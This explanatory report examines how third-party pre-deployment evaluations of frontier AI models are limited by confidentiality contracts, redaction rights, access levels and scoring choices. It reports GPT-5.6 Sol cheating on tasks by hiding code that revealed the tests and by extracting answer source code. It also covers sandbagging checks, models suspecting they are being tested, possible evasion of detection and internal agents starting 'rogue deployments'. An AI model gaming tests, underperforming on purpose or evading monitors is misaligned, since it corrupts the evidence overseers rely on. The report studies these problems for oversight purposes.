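# Checking findings about frontier AI models made under confidentiality agreements

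## What these findings are and what it would take to check them

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. Developers run many of these tests themselves, and several also bring in outside testers, called third-party evaluators, for their most capable models. These evaluators look mainly for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out AI research with little human help. They usually work under a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that gives them early access and limits what they may reveal. The public then gets anything from one sentence to a long report, about a version of the model that other researchers may never be able to query.

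A model is a large file of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts step by step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training; a developer saves many, and the released model is one of them. Evaluators rarely receive the weights. They send text to the model and get text back through an API, an interface to the developer's computers. For long tasks they wrap the model in a harness, software that supplies the prompts, gives the model tools such as a command line, stores its notes and determines when it must stop. A transcript is the full record of what the model read, wrote and did in one attempt. Every finding starts with a set of transcripts, which people or programs then score.

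### Who does the testing

The best-documented evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that measures how much models can do on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. Developers took part in twelve, and the other three were of Chinese models. METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepts access to the models and free use of them.

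Other evaluators specialise. In a late 2025 comparison of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute listed nine outside testers for OpenAI's GPT-5, including SecureBio for biological risks, Pattern Labs for hacking and Apollo Research for deceptive behaviour. Google DeepMind also used paid outside testers but did not name them. The institute found no mention of outside testers for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) named two, Frontier Design and METR.

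Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests models, and both had an unsettled 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. By mid-October, the Trump administration had dropped a request that developers keep new models from the institute until release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The problem at the American centre, a division of the Commerce Department now called CAISSI, is that its officials have begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In August, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking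 powers*. It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Evaluators seldom publish the dates of their work, but METR did for its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It received an early checkpoint through the API on 4 November 2025. The next day OpenAI gave it a second channel that also showed the model's reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers. METR also sent OpenAI questions about things it could not observe, such as whether anyone had suppressed relevant abilities in the model.

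METR received a second checkpoint on 7 November and answers to the most pressing questions on the 10th. On the 11th it learned that the second checkpoint was the final one. On the 12th it learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun everything. The results in the published report date from after this warning, except those METR marked as coming from an early checkpoint. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version on the 14th and published on the 19th.

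METR tested the model mainly by having it attempt 170 software tasks, for most of which METR knew how long skilled people take. It then fitted a curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR projected the trend six months ahead and concluded that further development would pose a low risk of the two dangers it had set out to assess: a tenfold speed-up of AI research, and models that keep themselves running outside human control. That conclusion rests partly on OpenAI's answers to the questions, which METR accepted without verification.

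METR wrote its own long report on that model. Its recent work with Anthropic has come out as a shorter summary in the system card, the document a developer publishes to describe a new model and its tests. METR (2026) drafted the summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary appeared on 9 November, and its observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early version of the model.

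Findings can also lose detail when a developer summarizes them in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states in its executive summary that the model remains far from replacing the company's researchers and that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It then gives one sentence to outside work: "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." METR (2026), which did part of that testing, explained in its own summary that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The two statements are compatible, but Anthropic's, read alone, suggests a firmer endorsement than METR gave.

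### How long evaluators get, and how deep they can look

Most testing windows are short. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the public figures, which an AI model researched and a person spot-checked. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025. In 2026, SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and the British institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long to develop. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR got ten for Claude Mythos 5.1 and later ten for Opus 5.5.

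The time available limits which tests an evaluator can run. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), Britain's AI Security Institute said that light automated testing took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, while work by human experts on a worrying result could take several weeks. A three-day window therefore allows little beyond automated testing, in which the institute itself had low confidence. But over a longer window of 20 business days, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a developer may change the model so much that the evaluator ends up describing a different model from the one that goes on sale.

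Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends text to the model and reads the replies. Grey-box access also shows the evaluator some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator train the model further on their own data. White-box access opens all the internal workings. Charnock and colleagues class even access to a version without safety training, or to the model's raw reasoning, as black-box. By that scheme, the deepest access that the Future of Life Institute recorded at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI in late 2025 was black-box.

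### Three kinds of check

**Re-analysis** means scoring or interpreting the saved transcripts again without running the model. It requires the transcripts, the scoring rules and someone with permission to read both, and it can be done even if the model is no longer available. It can expose a wrong score, a broken task or a conclusion that the records do not support. Scoring choices can also change a result greatly. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if the cheating attempts were counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes, and 71 hours if they were left out. All three figures come from the same set of runs, and METR trusted none of them. Re-analysis cannot show how the model would have done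 with a better prompt, or whether someone withheld a transcript.

An **exact rerun** repeats the test on the same checkpoint with the same harness. The developer must have kept the checkpoint and be willing to give access to it again, and the evaluator must hand over its software, prompts and scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that these conditions are often difficult to achieve, and that perfect reproduction may be infeasible where it would expose company secrets. Models also vary from run to run, so the second score will differ from the first, but if it falls within the first score's margin of error, the original result was probably not a fluke or a mistake. A rerun can't show whether the test measured the right thing, because it repeats any flaw in the design.

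**Replication on a released model** is the only kind the public can attempt. It requires money for API use and either the original harness or a fair imitation. A success shows that the model people can use has the ability in question, which for many purposes matters more than what an early checkpoint did. A failure is hard to interpret because later training may have removed the ability, new safeguards may block it, or the second team may have built a worse harness. It is not unusual for the tested model to differ from the released one. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the British institute could not properly test the final configuration before release.

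How much each check can do depends on what the evaluator claimed.

| Claim | Re-analysis | Exact rerun | Replication on a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score, such as a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes | Recomputes the score and exposes its dependence on scoring choices | Tests whether the score holds within its margin of error | Yields a score for what may be a different model; a gap has several possible causes |
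| "The model can do X" | One authentic transcript of a success is enough | Measures how often the model succeeds | A success proves it for the public version; a failure leaves the original claim standing |
| "We found no sign of Y" | May turn up a sign that the first readers missed | Adds more runs of the same search | Lets many people search in new ways; a sign of Y weakens the finding without proving it wrong |
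| A judgement of overall risk | Tests the reasoning, as far as the evidence is open | Tests single pieces of the evidence | Tests single pieces of the evidence, on what may be a different model |

Judgements of overall risk are hard to check because so much of their support lies outside any test. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on its background knowledge of trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR's own tests of the model were a supplement, so rerunning all of them perfectly would check only the smaller part of the case.

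### Why a negative finding is the hardest to check

One genuine transcript of a model breaking into a network proves that it has the ability, but failed attempts can never rule the ability out, because the model might succeed with prompts, tools or harnesses that nobody tried. The AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to have found the limit of what a model can do. Harder tasks help establish that limit only if the model fails them. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

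Findings about bad behaviour have the same problem, and a capable model may also notice that it is being tested. METR looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in 81 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max transcripts with visible reasoning and found none. However, an AI monitor screened 51 of those transcripts, and it had earlier caught only 79% of artificial examples. METR wrote of sandbagging that "it is not clear that we would find direct evidence". METR also ran the model ten times in each of three staged scenarios that tempt a model to do harm, and the model never did the harmful thing. Ten clean runs are weak evidence about a rare act, since even a model that did the harmful thing in a quarter of all runs would have about a 6% chance of ten clean ones.

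A clean result can even be a bad sign. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior, since it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer such tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. Repeating a search with the same prompts and monitor doesn't address that possibility, so a negative finding needs to be checked with a different search, by people with other ideas about where to look. They would need new access to the model, which confidentiality makes scarce.

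### Why both sides want secrecy

Developers have three main reasons for confidentiality, all of them serious. The first is to protect trade secrets. An unreleased model contains many, and some leak through its output. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities behind a model's words can reveal its size and architecture. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The second reason is to prevent theft of the weights, since anyone who has the file has the model. Deeper access gives an outsider a better chance of reconstructing parts of the model, so developers normally provide access through an API. The third reason is that transcripts can be dangerous in themselves. A record of a biology test may contain details about particular pathogens, and a record of a successful attack on a model's safeguards shows how to carry out another.

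Evaluators also have information to keep secret, mainly their test questions. If the questions end up in training data, a later model can score well from memory, which makes the test worthless. Evaluators therefore prefer that developers not store what passes through the API. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and xAI kept no record of this traffic, Anthropic offered settings that prevent storage, and OpenAI offered the same on request where technically feasible. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, however, METR could read the model's reasoning only by running tests through a channel where OpenAI could keep a copy of them.

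An evaluator that leaked confidential information would also soon lose its access, so METR takes elaborate precautions. It gives every unreleased model an animal codename and warns its staff that even confirming a lack of access reveals something (METR, 2026). Only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model wrote, and they work from a secret copy of the analysis code. METR staff who are not on the project therefore could not redo the analysis, and neither could people outside METR.

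## Finding out what the evaluator was allowed to publish

The weight a finding deserves depends partly on what the evaluator would have been allowed to publish if the test had gone badly. The contracts that set these terms are mostly secret, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) excerpts the company's agreements with outside testers in an appendix.

### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

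OpenAI's publication clause lets an evaluator use its work for research and academic publication on three conditions. The use must not be commercial, it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and the evaluator must submit the text for "review and approval in writing" before publishing. All three conditions apply, so even a paper containing no confidential information needs approval. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published wording doesn't limit the review to those grounds or set a deadline for it.

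Confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs and any work the evaluator "created or discovered" by using them. The evaluator's scores and conclusions are therefore also confidential. A separate definition covers all the work an evaluator does under the contract and the contract's terms, so an evaluator can't explain what it agreed to unless OpenAI permits it or has already made the passage public, as it did with these excerpts.

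Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on the date when the evaluator proposes to publish. If the evaluator tests a model in July and OpenAI releases it in August, a report proposed for September concerns a public model. If OpenAI postpones the release, the same report stays confidential. The definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of a model. Some of these never reach the public, such as an early checkpoint that OpenAI replaced before release, or a "helpful-only" version that also answers harmful requests, which OpenAI gives to some testers. Read literally, the clause keeps results from both confidential indefinitely, even after the model launches. OpenAI can make exceptions, as it did for METR's early-checkpoint results on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

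Under another excerpt, information stops being confidential two years after the evaluator received it, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. The excerpt also exempts noncommercial research that uses the publicly available version of a model. It permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This excerpt calls the evaluator a "Receiving Party" or "Researcher", while the others use "Supplier", so it may come from a different contract, and the two-year limit may not apply to every evaluator working with OpenAI.

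### What happens if the model never comes out

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Suppose, hypothetically, that an outside evaluator had received a checkpoint on 1 September and found a serious fault. The model would remain unreleased for as long as OpenAI held it back, whatever date the evaluator proposed. The transcripts, scores and report would all be confidential, and the evaluator would need written permission to publish any of them.

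If the contract also has the two-year limit, the evaluator's duty to keep most of this material secret would end on 1 September 2028, when the finding would be mainly of historical interest. OpenAI could still argue that parts of the material were trade secrets, and it would have a case wherever the results revealed how it had trained the model or a successor. The excerpts don't name anyone to settle such a dispute. The approval requirement in the publication clause also has no expiry date, so an evaluator could be free of its duty of secrecy and still lack permission to publish.

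As of 23 November 2026, the list of evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* included no outside finding on GPT-6.1 Astra. METR may never have tested the model, so the omission isn't evidence that OpenAI blocked a report. METR's staff avoid confirming even that they lack access to a model, so outsiders can't tell whether METR didn't test it or wasn't allowed to publish the results. What the public knows about the model's failings came from OpenAI and the press.

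The rule also means that an evaluator can lose the freedom to publish a finding if it is bad enough to persuade the developer to shelve the model. The public may have less need to know about a model it can't use, but the developer's own staff may go on using it, and METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment.

### The terms METR has worked under

METR usually attaches a note to its reports describing the terms it worked under, and those terms have changed several times since 2025. The table compares METR's evaluations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with four later or larger pieces of work: METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026); Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026); and two METR reports dated 5 November 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration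 at Anthropic in October 2026* and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| Work | Could a company stop publication? | What could it remove? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Yes: OpenAI had to review and approve the reports | Material that rested on non-public information | METR cut some details on GPT-5; it reports no change to its conclusions or tone in either case |
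| Frontier Risk Report (early 2026) | No, but a company could leave silently before approving the use of its information | Any non-public information about itself, or its name | Four companies took part; METR made minor edits after they saw a draft |
| Review of 20 October 2026 | Yes: Anthropic had a veto | Any part | Anthropic removed nothing |
| Two reports of 5 November 2026 | No, by Anthropic's account | Any non-public information, by METR's account | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for one of them |

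OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an "informal understanding" that the team would look for confidential information and leave conclusions about risk alone. But METR said OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

METR employee Lucas Sato listed in a forum comment what METR had removed from its GPT-5 report: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this affected the conclusions or the tone. For anyone checking the work, the reasoning extracts are probably the biggest loss, because another reader might have interpreted that raw evidence differently.

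**The Frontier Risk Report** was a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft to notify them, without asking for their approval.

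METR called the companies' lack of an approval right a meaningful improvement. But a company still had some control, because it could read its private report and then leave before approving any disclosure. The public would not know if a fifth company had done so. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It attributed these choices partly to its need for good working relationships. A reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

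METR stood by its conclusions, which were not especially flattering. It found that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small, though not highly robust, "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

**Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.** In a different arrangement, Anthropic writes a report and METR, an outside organization, checks it, including the passages withheld from the public. For a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the text it had redacted and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR also received the unredacted text for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which discusses the redactions in the public version.

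These reviews can be critical. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the 20 October review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic did neither and that they changed none of their conclusions during its publication review. They made minor changes in response to its feedback.

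**The October 2026 terms.** That review came out five days after Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a new arrangement, but it followed the old terms because METR had started work earlier. A report's date therefore doesn't reliably show which terms applied. Under the new arrangement, METR publishes the results of its own risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic.

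Sizov (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

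In both reports of 5 November, METR describes a wider power, writing that Anthropic "had rights to redact any non-public information". This work may have had its own terms, or the categories may be broader in practice than they sound. Until someone explains the difference, the note attached to a report is the better guide to what the developer could redact from it. Anthropic said its redactions in the assessment of AI research were aimed at information that could accelerate other developers. That description could cover a great deal in a report about how much AI speeds up AI development.

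### Other evaluators

Much less is public about other evaluators' terms. OpenAI says its contract excerpts illustrate its agreements for pre-deployment work in general. It also says it reviewed Apollo Research's report on o1 and Irregular's report on GPT-5 for confidentiality and accuracy before they were published. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result.

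Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its criteria for evaluators include independence, which rules out holding equity in the company they evaluate. There is not even a general account for some developers. The survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had six questions on external pre-deployment testing, but xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not return it.

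### The redaction summary statement

In a redaction summary statement, an evaluator says whether anything removed from its report mattered to its conclusions. Readers need this statement because they can't judge the importance of text they haven't seen, and some cuts leave no visible gap. The evaluator has seen the full and redacted versions, so it can judge whether the remaining evidence still supports the conclusions.

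A statement can be clean or qualified. The one on the Frontier Risk Report was nearly clean: apart from what the text noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". METR's statement on the assessment of AI research at Anthropic was heavily qualified. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. In the other report from that day, METR gave a milder statement, saying that the text describes every redaction important to its conclusions.

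These statements work only if the evaluator has the right to publish a qualified one. If the company could delete a bad statement, the warning sign would be a report with no statement. An evaluator with that right must still decide what counts as important. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR called this judgment subjective. It acknowledged that companies had removed interesting details that supported its main claims, but it did not qualify its statement as a result. A redaction summary also can't cover a report that was never published or a claim the evaluator decided not to make.

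### Are these terms good enough?

METR argues that confidentiality makes useful exchanges possible. It considers it valuable for developers to share technical details privately, and reasonable for them to check that a report doesn't accidentally leak those details. It also wants to try out methods of outside evaluation before adding the friction of a formal oversight relationship. But it warned readers not to treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public can rely on.

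In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that this warning does not go far enough. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR itself disclosed the social ties, and also that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff.

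Gyges is right that METR depends on access, and METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that this dependence affected some decisions. But METR has still published disagreements. In one of the November reports, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The evidence so far suggests that METR will contradict a company on a main conclusion but give way on smaller points.

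Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, proposes a more demanding standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but argues that they should have to trust the evaluators' scientific judgment as little as possible. They should be able to read the evidence and form their own views, which would also help them tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. Even METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which Cotra thinks came fairly close to this ideal, left out the prompts and the code.

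Readers can't rely on evaluators' informal remarks to fill the gaps in a report. In its confidentiality policy, METR tells staff to base comments about developers only on public information and to avoid blanket statements about how capable a company's models are. Their silence about a model therefore isn't evidence of what they saw.

### How withheld reports distort the record

Suppose evaluators test 1,000 models, 20% of which have a serious fault. The tests detect 80% of the faulty models and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones.

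| | Faulty models | Sound models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable report | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Favourable report | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Suppose evaluators write 1,000 reports, of which 200 are unfavourable, and developers block half of the unfavourable reports and none of the favourable ones. The public then sees 100 unfavourable reports and 800 favourable ones, so the unfavourable share falls from 20% to 11%. In general, if U is the unfavourable share of all reports and developers block a fraction w of the unfavourable ones, the unfavourable share of published reports is (1 − w)U / (1 − wU).

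Of the 800 models with a favourable report, 40 are faulty, so the chance that such a model is faulty is still 5%. That would hold even if developers blocked every unfavourable report. But among the 900 models with published reports, 120 are faulty, or 13%, so someone who judged the whole industry by those reports would put the fault rate well below the true 20%.

The reassuring part of this result depends on several assumptions, the most important being that developers either block a report or leave it alone. If they instead got evaluators to soften half of the unfavourable reports until they read as favourable, there would be 900 favourable reports, 120 of them about faulty models. The chance that a model with a favourable report is faulty would rise from 5% to 13%. Pressure on the wording of reports is therefore worse than a veto for someone deciding about a single model.

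The example also assumes that faults are all or nothing, that the error rates are known, and that evaluators test every model. The last assumption is false. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute in September 2026. Untested models make a missing report harder to interpret. If evaluators tested every model, a missing report could only be a blocked one, and the model would have an 80% chance of being faulty. If there were also 1,000 untested models with the same 20% fault rate, a model without a report would have only about a 25% chance of being faulty. Developers who avoid outside tests can thus make it harder to tell when others have blocked a report.

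The 50% blocking rate and the other figures are made up. Nobody outside the companies can measure the real rate as long as evaluators are not allowed to reveal which tests took place.

### Questions for a note on independence

- **Could the company stop the report, or only remove parts of it?** The word "review" can describe either power.
- **Are the limits on that power in the contract?** OpenAI's promise to leave METR's conclusions alone was only an informal understanding.
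- **Which versions of the model could the evaluator write about?** Permission to discuss the released model may not extend to an early checkpoint or a helpful-only version.
- **Could the evaluator have disclosed an important redaction?** If so, a clean redaction summary is good evidence. If not, it means little.
- **Could the company have withdrawn without anyone knowing?** If so, the published reports may come from the companies that had least to hide.
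- **What changed after the company read the draft?** A list of changes, like Sato's for GPT-5, is better than an assurance that they were minor.
- **What would the evaluator lose by publishing bad news?** An evaluator that takes no payment may still need the company's permission to test its next model.

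## Establishing which model was tested and how it was scored

Even an evaluator that is free to publish everything must report at least nine things before others can repeat its test: the exact checkpoint, whether the model's safeguards were on, how much the model could reason before answering, the harness, the budget, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, the results the evaluator left out, and whether the evaluator could read the model's reasoning. Changing any of these can change the result, sometimes enough to hide the difference between a model and its successor.

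### The model and its settings

A product name does not identify a checkpoint. METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 covers a snapshot called "Model 3 Early" in another METR report, published four days earlier. Outsiders could match the two only because METR pointed out the link. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same model can appear in public databases as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", depending on who reports the score.

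McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a stricter rule for developers' reports on chemical and biological tests. A developer must state whether any version it tested was identical to the released one. If none was, the developer should also estimate how much the tested and released versions differ in ability.

Safeguards can lower a model's score without lowering its underlying ability, since a model fails any question it refuses. Evaluators therefore like to test a version without safeguards as well, to see what someone might get out of the model after bypassing them. But removing safeguards can damage a model. McCaslin and colleagues point to OpenAI's o1, which did better with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. Testing both versions and reporting both scores is safest.

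Many current models can also reason for longer or shorter before answering, and this difference alone may cause two reports on the same checkpoint to disagree. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, proposes rejecting papers without review unless they report a short set of core items, including the exact model version and, where it applies, the reasoning mode.

### Harness, budget and number of attempts

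The harness matters most on long tasks. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so some harnesses use compaction, which condenses older parts of the record to let the model keep working. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.5 did better on the company's simulated computer networks when the harness used compaction. An evaluator using a harness without compaction would have underestimated the model.

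The right harness depends on the claim. For estimating the most a model can do, OpenAI recommends the strongest set-up a capable user would reasonably use. For comparing models, it recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, with one shared harness or a small set chosen in advance. METR intends its time horizons for comparison, so it reuses a few harnesses. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR chooses and adjusts a harness on a small set of practice tasks before running the model on a separate, larger set.

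Evaluators usually set the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. OpenAI reports that models performed up to 59% better on a simulated network attack when Britain's AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the results are lower bounds on what the models can do.

OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success. Suppose each attempt at a network attack costs $50 and 2% succeed. An attacker would spend $2,500 per success on average, which may be cheap for breaking into a company, but a report that gave only the 2% success rate would make the model look harmless.

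Evaluators must also state the number of attempts, because some report the average and others the best of several. A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten. More attempts can't replace more tasks, though. METR launches six runs of each task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so a seventh attempt at most of them would have added little.

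### Scoring and access to reasoning

In 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models look for faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's format had one correct option per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, in which a model must find every correct option. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI had also used an early variant with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

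Evaluators can judge a score better if they can also read the model's reasoning. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag if it understood that high scores might block its release or lead to training that removed its knowledge. Its scores of 99.6% or 100% on the three versions of the test were reassuring on their own, but Apollo could also read the reasoning. In 52% of these runs, and in none of the comparison runs, Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested.

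### GPT-5.6 Sol: three time horizons from the same runs

METR's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. To find the length of most of its tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The curve it fits to the model's results is logistic, and one way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

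where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The model itself usually finishes such tasks faster than a person.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, along with the raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

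The difficulty was cheating, which METR defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The model hid code in some intermediate submissions that would reveal the tests METR would run on its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
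|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model, and the resulting interval extended to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

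METR endorsed none of the figures because they depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The suite also has too few long tasks for a model this capable, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In a simplified case where b is 1, a model that succeeds on half of all 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 16 hours, but the horizon rises to 64 hours if it succeeds on 80% of them and to 144 hours at 90%. Changing the scores of a few runs on the longest tasks can therefore multiply the estimate.

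METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Repeating METR's own runs would therefore check little of the evidence for this conclusion, as with Mythos 5.1.

Anyone trying to repeat the runs would also lack some necessary information. METR named the suite, described its access and showed the effect of each scoring rule, which is more than most evaluators do. But its post did not state whether the time-horizon runs used the ordinary or the railfree version, what the reasoning setting and token limit were, or how many runs it classed as cheating. These omissions matter because METR believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. A second team using slightly different prompts might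 see less cheating and get a different horizon from the same checkpoint.

GPT-5.4 had a milder version of the same problem. Its first-pass results implied a horizon of roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. An evaluator who skipped this review could report about twice the horizon from the same transcripts.

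METR has since extended its tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements on 20 November. The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks should make high scores easier to measure, but open-ended tasks need human judges. A second team therefore also has to know who the judges were, whether they knew that a model had written the work, and how often they agreed.

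### Three reporting standards

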